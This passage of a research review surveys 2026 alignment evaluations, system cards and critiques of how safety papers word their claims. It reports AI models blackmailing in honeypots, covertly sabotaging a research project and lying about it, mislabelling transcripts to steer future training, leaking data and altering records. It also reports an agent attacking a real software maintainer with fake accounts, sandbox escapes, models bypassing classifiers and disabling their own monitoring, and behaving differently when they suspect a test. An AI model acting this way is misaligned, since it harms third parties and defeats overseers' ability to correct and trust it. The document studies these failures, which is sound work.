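Even so, Kutasov and colleagues warn against this kind of training. It lowered the score on the honeypots but did not reduce misbehaviour in a held-out automated audit, which uses another AI model to try to provoke many kinds of bad behaviour. The developer then has a model that is about as misaligned as before and a test that no longer detects the misalignment. They think it is sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, but they regarded blackmail as a symptom of a broader fault.

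Anthropic gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on near-copies of the blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic changed many other things between those models, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that training on near-copies generalizes poorly, but it agrees with the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4.

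The only other released model that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test was Haiku 4.5, the first in the record of perfect scores. Its score is therefore weak evidence of a general improvement. The later models did not have this training, but the footnote's warning about what their training data may have included applies to their scores. The experiments are more convincing than the record because Anthropic had pre-trained both Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 before it published the test.

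### Advice, documents and stories

The last row of the table comes from data that looks very different from the test. In each conversation, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gives advice. In one example, a security specialist at a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude, which has no tools and faces no temptation itself, declines to name a figure, suggests ways to speed up the approvals, and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

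This dataset was 28 times smaller than the 85 million tokens of near-copies but matched their result. It also produced the best overall score on an older version of the automated audit, so the improvement went beyond the honeypots. The public article mentions the 85-million-token dataset only in a caption and does not give the 1% rate in its text, so readers may well assume that the advice data matched the 3% result.

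Nearly all the benefit depended on the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. This is separate from the classifier rules of the same name. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues report that this was 19 times the rate with rewriting, which was therefore about 1%. In the introduction to their post, they round this down and say that the advice data reduced misalignment "to zero".

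Anthropic also tried to change what the model had learned about AI before any chat training. It fine-tuned a base model on AI-written documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Many of the stories showed an AI character setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its reasons. They were not specifically about blackmail. After a little ordinary chat training, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents and stories.

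That reduction is large, but 19% is far from zero, and the method needs much more text than the advice data does. One collection of more than 300 million tokens cut the rate from over 60% to 25%, and results were still improving with size at 350 million. The 65% is not comparable with the 22% in the table, because the 65% covers only the blackmail scenario and comes from a model that had received much less safety training. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories helped. Any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well as those about psychological health.

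In another experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The models that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others throughout.

Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. The post's introduction says this "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment, but the results section describes "a small but significant improvement" in how quickly the model got better. Both discrepancies make the results sound stronger in the introduction than the experiments showed, although neither changes the main finding.

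Neither post reports an alignment tax, but readers can't tell whether there was one, because the posts give no rates of false refusal and no mathematics or programming scores from before and after the training. Kutasov and colleagues call the advice dataset "pareto-optimal", but they compare misalignment and the amount of data, not usefulness. Learning to deliberate about ethics might make a model decline more legitimate work or lecture its users. The data was also meant to teach nuanced advice, which could have the opposite effect.

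### Four new failures in summer 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in models from six companies. They invented situations in which an agent could do harm, had an AI auditor play the users and simulate the tools, and kept refining the scenarios that produced bad behaviour. They then ran three fixed scenarios 20 times with each model. Anthropic's Samuel Bowman is an author of both this study and the technical post.

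In the first, an agent has spent two months at an AI company on a research project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent, and the project lead has overruled the objection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data with zeros, so the procedure had no effect, and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the lead asked pointed questions. Gemini covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of its 20 runs. No Claude model did so in any of 100 runs, although some openly blocked or changed the work without permission.

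In the second scenario, the founder of a failing company has paid himself $35,000 and asks an agent to help him hide the payment from investors. The measure is how often the agent altered company records. In the third, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and its leaders have dismissed the agent's concerns. The measure is how often the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company.

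The fourth failure is mislabeling by AI models that grade other models. A model had to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction, such as one to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt included a warning that such labels would train future models not to refuse. The last column below shows the share of wrong labels in 90 attempts.

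| Claude model | Covert sabotage | Open interference | Altered records | Leaked information | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74% |

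Claude models did comparatively well in the fraud scenario, where DeepSeek V4 altered records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19. Claude models did badly at labelling transcripts, however. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that "compliant" labels would discourage the behaviour in the transcript, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts had not changed, so the model was evidently choosing labels for their consequences. Stricter instructions greatly reduced the errors. With the original instructions and an explicit option to decline, Claude models mostly declined, but still gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of attempts.

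Models from other companies gave wrong labels only 1% to 14% of the time under the original warning. But the researchers had chosen transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral stand. Other companies' models might fail the same way on other subjects.

The table's rates are also uncertain, since zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%, and 3 out of 20 with anything from about 5% to 36%. Opus 4.5's zero for leaking is easy to misread because the count leaves out coaching someone else to leak, for which the study has no reliable automated measure. In an earlier run, the system blocked that model's attempt to email outside auditors. The model then gave a frightened junior employee the evidence, explained how she could reach researchers at other companies, and helped her word a post that would look like an innocent question.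 The rates also don't estimate how often Claude would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for situations that cause trouble and developed some of them against Opus 4.5.

These failures don't refute the May result, since they occurred in different scenarios, and Lynch and colleagues credit Anthropic with substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The absence of covert sabotage is also encouraging, because users can still correct a model that interferes openly. But the failures rule out a broader reading of the May claim, that Claude no longer acts against the people it works for. Kutasov and colleagues did not claim this, and they warned that their tests might miss other harmful actions.

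In most of these cases, Claude acted on a moral objection, so training a model to reason about ethics may make such interference more likely. The training data was meant to discourage it by showing a model that voices its disagreement and then defers to people. Neither study tests whether the training increases interference, because neither compares how models with and without it behave in the new scenarios.

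Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for reading words from a model's internal activity. While Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails in the blackmail test, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in that activity before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Lynch and colleagues report that the rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

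Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* had already described a similar finding by Anthropic, in which suppressing such internal signals increased misaligned behaviour in some cases. A rate of 7% is still far below Opus 4's 96%, and tampering with a model's internal activity may have side effects. But some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test. The experiment covers a model trained on near-copies, so it doesn't show how Opus 4.5 and later models would respond.

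### OpenAI's tests of whether good behaviour spreads

OpenAI tried a version of the document method and got a much weaker result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes the experiment, which used a model the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is an extra stage between pre-training and the training that turns a model into an assistant. OpenAI trained one version of the model on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs faced a choice and did the right thing. It trained a second version on the same number of documents in which the AIs did the wrong thing, and a third version skipped midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

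On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On agent tests, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI concluded that the documents "did not meaningfully improve the alignment of our model" and published the work as an early negative result. Scores on science questions and programming hardly differed between the versions, so the documents had no visible alignment tax.

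The documents did help in one of the chat tests, a version of the blackmail scenario. Both models trained on them behaved substantially better than the one that was not, and the model trained on documents about good AIs did best. A team that measured only blackmail would have reported a success. OpenAI raises the possibility that training on text about AI safety simply made the subject more prominent to the model, or that it helped the model recognise tests.

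Anthropic saw more benefit than OpenAI, but the two results are compatible because the companies' methods differed. OpenAI's documents all described AIs choosing between a good and a bad action, while Anthropic's were more varied and taught the character of one particular assistant. Anthropic also combined its documents with safety training, and most of its published comparisons use honeypots. The amount of text does not explain the difference, because Anthropic's largest collections were about the same size as OpenAI's. Both companies' documents also gave reasons, with OpenAI's explaining why the AI had rejected the bad option. OpenAI remained interested in other kinds of document.

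OpenAI had more success with rewards. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their training made a model more resistant to emergent misalignment, and they also tested how far its benefits spread. They wrote conversations covering fifteen traits in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, and rewarded the model for showing the relevant trait. The model scored higher than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

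In a further experiment, the special conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on programming tasks. In another, the researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and found no significant improvement on a representative set of tests. The benefit therefore came from what the researchers rewarded and not from the subject of the conversations.

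Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured downsides that Anthropic's posts leave out. The specially trained model scored at least as well as the comparison model on all four capability tests, and its score on a difficult programming benchmark rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. But refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which they call "a meaningful relative increase". Refusals do not account for all of the benefit, since the specially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests among questions that both models answered.

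The researchers looked separately at 16 tests built from real user data to check whether the model was merely recognising tests. The model did better on 14 of them, though by only 3.6 points on average. The researchers describe the work as evidence for a promising direction "rather than a complete solution".

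## System cards of 2026: lower failure rates and models that suspect a test

OpenAI could check for test recognition with tests built from real user data. Developers have little such data for rare and dangerous behaviour, so they depend on invented scenarios. During 2026, failure rates in some of those scenarios fell steeply, while models more often suspected they were being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models show both changes. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), each Mythos model shares its underlying model with the Fable model of the same number. Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

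### What Mythos 5 did during a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that protect public models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no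 real-world harm resulted.

The model had called its targets "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at the institute, then tested how much it mattered whether the model believed this. They went back to a point just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator replaced the internet, so the model could not reach anyone.

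After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would do harm, so a developer who had only interviewed them about the situation would have been falsely reassured.

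Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents of its own in July. In a later assessment of four incidents, Anthropic explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error in them had connected Claude to the real internet. In these tests, it was therefore more reasonable to believe the targets were simulated than in the institute's exercise.

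The incidents led Anthropic to raise its published estimate of residual risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing the company's increased uncertainty after the incidents. Few of the mitigations in earlier sections came with an estimate that the developer later revised for the worse.

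### From 39% to 3.1%

Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Kovacs (2026) put the safety result in the headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where a model can work without touching anything outside it. Anthropic had deliberately weakened one and counted how often models used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

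According to the same article, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company also looked for unspoken suspicion. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test seemed to have influenced something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card.

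| Model | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts in which awareness seemed to influence a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The first column is an average over scenarios in which the model suspected a test and scenarios in which it did not, so it needs to be read together with the second. Real users mostly encounter the model's behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, unless it mistakes ordinary work for one. In the extreme case where Mythos 5.2 never breaks out of the sandbox when it suspects a test, its rate in the remaining scenarios is 3.1% ÷ (1 − a), where a is the share of scenarios in which it suspects one.

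| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Rate in the remaining scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

The improvement on Mythos 5 would still be very large at 43%, but at 92%, suspicion could account for all of it, assuming that Mythos 5 itself suspected nothing. The last row uses a figure from another test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

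The lower rows are not estimates, because neither 43% nor 96% comes from the sandbox test. A model can also consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is somewhat reassuring, because its sandbox rate was almost the same as Mythos 5.2's even though its awareness score in the audits was seven points lower. The sandbox rate therefore does not simply follow the awareness score. A real improvement in behaviour probably explains part of the fall from 39%, but the published figures do not show how much.

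Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse, depending on the kind of test it suspects. A model that thinks its values are being tested has a reason to behave well, whereas one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise with simulated targets has an excuse to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues saw both patterns. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated, sometimes on very poor evidence, such as a project file written for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. Newer Anthropic models more often recognised a possible alignment test, and when they did, they generally did not attack.

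The researchers had no attacking transcripts from Opus 5.5 in this experiment. They think its improvement over earlier models "may be partially explained" by greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents a disagreement over whether better training or recognition of the test explains the result, but the institute's wording is compatible with both. The researchers left out this experiment's results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because the model recognised simulations too often for them to trust any conclusion.

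cheema objects that Anthropic reports how common awareness is but says little or nothing about its effect on behaviour, whether in size or direction. The company could study this as it did in the blackmail test, by switching off the internal patterns associated with being tested. In the sandbox test, that would give a rough value for the rate without suspicion.

Such experiments depend on how well the tools work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable and that the company already uses such methods in production monitors. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The 43% figure comes from readings of internal activity, so the same caution applies to it.

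Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5, for example, said so while it was attacking a real person. Good behaviour in such a test deserves less weight, for the reason Anthropic gave when it withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 a year earlier.

### Costs and remaining risks in the cards

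The system cards of autumn 2026 describe some drawbacks openly. Anthropic writes that the classifiers guarding Fable 5.1 against misuse in cybersecurity "will continue to block some benign or borderline uses". It adds that they do this less often than Fable 5's safeguards did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A customer can learn from this which model to avoid for security work, but not how often the work will be interrupted, because the card's summary gives no rate. On robustness, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence" of a critical jailbreak, a claim limited to what the testing covered.

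The same summary lists several ways the model got worse. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false. It was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also found it unusually good at controlling its chain of thought and at carrying out hidden side tasks, and took this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

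Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, also from September, shows a tradeoff within a single test. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. The first result alone would have suggested that Anthropic had reduced false refusals with no downside. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the low refusal rate overstates what an attacker could get from the product. The company had also set the model's cyber classifiers with a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it worked on their false positives. Nothing in the tests supports the forecast that the wider margin will be temporary, but Anthropic's earlier retraining of the Fable 5 biology classifier makes it believable.

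While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching other agents with those checks disabled. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. This behavior occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model), but a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million completions.

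By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had publicly described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government health-insurance portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. Four days after Fortune's report, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

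Case reports show what a failure looks like, which a percentage can't. But the count of 19 depends on how much work the agents did and how hard the company looked, as well as how often the agents failed, so it isn't a failure rate. A developer that monitors its agents more closely will find more cases, and may look worse than a less careful competitor.

### Delay as a cost

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

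This decision deprived customers of everything they could have done with the model. An alignment tax calculated from benchmark scores would not include that loss, because shelving a model doesn't change its scores. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Companies rarely report delay as a downside of safety measures, though it may be the largest downside for a company that competes on speed. The wait for a replacement seems to have been short, however. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

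The decision also gives outsiders evidence that OpenAI's standard has had an effect at least once, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed it. If every model had passed, outsiders couldn't have told whether the requirements, however demanding, would ever stop a release. Astra's failure doesn't show that the models which pass are safe, particularly if they recognise the alignment tests better than Astra did.

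### Do the results support the conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman made the best-known criticism of such documents in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), which covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies published test results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous in areas such as biology and hacking. But often the models did well on the tests, and the reports did not explain why those results were reassuring.

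In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes much the same complaint about the November card. In one exercise, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second, more serious threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks which result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz argues that without a cutoff set in advance, the judgement is "a function of vibes", though one that usually turns out well.

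Mowshowitz also rejects the card's conclusion about the automation of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. The estimate of 1.9 is below 2, but if the true figure could be 3, it is weak evidence that the doubling has not happened.

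Anthropic has partly answered the general criticism by publishing its reasoning. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, most with a stated level of confidence. One is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". They concern its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training models badly, the training of its current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

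Four weak arguments can together make a strong one if each can fail without the others. But if models have been recognising tests, the results for current models are less reassuring, and the experience with earlier models may be too. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Readers can at least see which parts of the argument it would weaken, which they couldn't do from a rating of "low" alone.

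The Mythos 5.1 card also reports that a version of the model without safety training scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sound, but they would apply equally to a reassuring score on the same test.

According to UK AISI, this kind of evidence is hard to produce because alignment tests have to determine whether a model *will* misbehave when it has the opportunity, while capability tests measure what it *can* do. Solving a hard problem shows that a model is able to solve it, but a model that behaves well in a hundred scenarios may still behave badly in the next.

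### Outside evaluators and the right to publish

Outside tests are not always reported independently. In a note on its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) says that it drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The observations date from 23 September and are based on ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR refers readers to its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which used much more internal information and is the source of the 1.9 figure.

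Two developers loosened these terms in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

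These limits could matter a lot here. A redaction might remove the number of tasks that agents performed, which readers need to calculate the rate of incidents. A delay might hold back a critical report until after customers have adopted the model. Still, an evaluator who can say openly that a company removed something is in a much stronger position than one whose text the company can edit.

UK AISI and Anthropic used another compromise for the July incident. A few researchers at each organisation read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Each organisation then published its own analysis. Järviniemi and colleagues report that UK AISI is also giving METR access to the transcripts for a separate review.

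## How alignment papers word their claims

Nobody appears to have published a full count of how often alignment papers present a mitigation as a fix and how often as a tradeoff, but examples of both are easy to find. The title *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* presents the method as a fix. Bayoumi and colleagues list among their main conclusions that robustness involves a growing tradeoff. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a search for good combinations of defences that discards any that make the model much less useful, then weighs the rest by protection, usefulness and memory use. These examples are only illustrations, so they don't show which style is more common.

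*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) reports a count based on the titles of 28,560 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2023 to 2025. In that count, about 58–64% of the alignment papers were about changes to training, and these outnumbered papers about safeguards for deployed systems by roughly 8 to 12 times. Titles can show what kind of mitigation researchers study, but seldom its drawbacks. Other researchers have counted how often alignment papers discuss limitations and studied how boldly machine learning researchers in general write.

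### Navaie's pilot and audit

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Four were about RLHF, three about safety evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), two about interpretability and one about robustness.

| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
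| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

The first row is evidence against the idea that alignment researchers hide the limitations of their work. Navaie acknowledges this but calls the test a deliberately low bar, since any substantive passage beyond boilerplate would pass. In *LimGen* (2024), a manual check of 60 research papers found that many listed future work as limitations. In more than half of the papers, though, the stated limitation gave readers information they could not easily have worked out from the rest of the text.

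Only the three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation and the one on robustness reported worst-case results, and attacks are the subject of all four anyway. None of the RLHF papers reported any, although RLHF is itself a mitigation.

Navaie considers the zero in the last row the strongest result, and argues that even the upper limit of 28% shows that independent verification is uncommon. But the count includes only verification that a paper itself cites, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of results nobody else has seen. Two groups had re-tested the unlearning method RMU within seven months, yet the original RMU paper would still count as unverified. The result therefore suggests that claims are usually unverified when they are published, but it doesn't show whether they are verified later. Developers can still arrange some outside testing before they publish, as Anthropic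 did when it invited people to attack its classifiers.

Navaie coded all ten papers alone and describes the figures as indicative. A full study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is in progress.

For a separate audit, Navaie chose eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023, including the InstructGPT paper and the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Each paper received a score of 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (meets the standard) on each of the eight principles in Navaie's proposed code. Navaie gives averages for four groups of papers, and combining those averages gives the following results.

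| Principle | Average score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Claims in proportion to the evidence | 1.00 |
| Guidance on what the results do and do not imply | 1.00 |
| Openness about code, data and methods | 0.63 |
| Independent verification | 0.63 |
| Red-teaming | 0.50 |
| Lasting care of data and code | 0.38 |
| Full reporting, including failures and conflicts of interest | 0.00 |
| Structured account of uncertainty | 0.00 |

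A paper can disclose its method's drawbacks and still score zero for full reporting. The InstructGPT paper, for example, reported the model's lower benchmark scores but scored zero. The standard also requires main outcomes chosen in advance and a way to correct errors after publication. For uncertainty, it requires a register of assumptions, known gaps and possible failures. Navaie's rules favour the lower score in doubtful cases.

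Navaie also wrongly writes that independent verification scored "near zero across all groups audited". It scored zero only in the red-teaming group and between 0.75 and 1 in the other three. The mistake exaggerates a gap that the proposed code is meant to close.

The eight papers are not a random sample, and one person did most of the scoring. A second coder scored three of the papers and gave the same score in 83% of cases. Navaie offers the audit as evidence that other people can use the scoring system, not as a survey of the field.

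### Counting sensational words

In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) counted sensational words in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. They used an existing scheme with categories such as novelty, importance and rigour. The rate rose from 1.10 sensational words per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. It rose more slowly in preprints outside machine learning, and the gap widened faster after late 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available. Rangarajan and Krishnan treat the influence of these assistants as a hypothesis.

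The trend toward promotional language began before chatbots and extends beyond computer science. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites an analysis of about 2.4 million abstracts from US-funded biomedical research, in which 139 promotional adjectives became significantly more common between 1985 and 2020.

Word counts are quick to do and easy to repeat, but they leave out context. *Hype or not?* (2025) points out that the same word may be promotional in one sentence and not in another. A list that included "robust", for instance, would count a technical term in AI safety as promotional. Rangarajan and Krishnan say that their categories capture language that goes "beyond what the evidence warrants", but a word count cannot establish this because it does not assess the evidence. Some of the increase may be justified, since machine learning systems improved greatly between 2015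 and 2024.

### Separating style from results

In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) tried to solve this problem by holding a paper's content fixed. They collected 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, another large conference, between 2017 and 2025. For each paper, one AI model extracted the methods, experiments and results. A model then wrote 30 new abstracts from these, each in a different style, such as that of a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" or the well-known researcher Yann LeCun. GPT-4o compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and chose the one in each pair that made stronger claims.

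A standard formula turns these choices into a score:

chance that GPT-4o judges A bolder than B = πA / (πA + πB)

Here πA and πB are the strengths of the two abstracts' styles, and an abstract's score is the logarithm of its strength. If A scores one point higher than B, GPT-4o should pick A about 73% of the time. Abstracts that make narrow claims and stress limitations score low, while those that stress novelty and impact score high, so the score comes fairly close to measuring whether an abstract reports a tradeoff or a fix.

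Boldness had practically no correlation with reviewers' ratings (−0.015). But among papers with similar ratings, years and subfields, each extra point of boldness went with about 25 more citations, 3 more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and 2 or 3 more tweets. One extra point in the average reviewer rating went with about 89 more citations. These are correlations, and bold abstracts may attract readers for other reasons, such as a more fashionable topic or more famous authors. A few very highly cited papers could also skew these averages.

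The scores fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and then rose sharply. Among submissions for 2024 and 2025, AI had written an estimated 21% of the text in the boldest tenth of abstracts and 9% in the most cautious tenth. Qiu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the increase is "largely driven by" AI writing tools. Their results section is closer to what they showed, claiming only that the increase is "more consistent with" this explanation than with an independent change in authors' behaviour. Researchers who want a bold abstract may also be more likely to ask an AI model for one.

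The measure depends on AI at every step, so Qiu and colleagues asked 42 people with computer science degrees to judge 69 of the comparisons. The majority agreed with GPT-4o in 88% of them. Two random halves of the 30 styles also gave similar rankings of the papers. These checks support the ranking by boldness but don't show that the boldest abstracts are wrong.

### Comparing claims with a paper's own evidence

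*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as overstated when it is stronger or broader than its own paper's methods and results justify. The researchers used eight AI models to pick out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers, find the relevant passages, tables and figures, and score each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). When the models also saw the reviewers' comments, their scores rose by only 0.028 on average. The researchers then trained smaller models to predict the scores.

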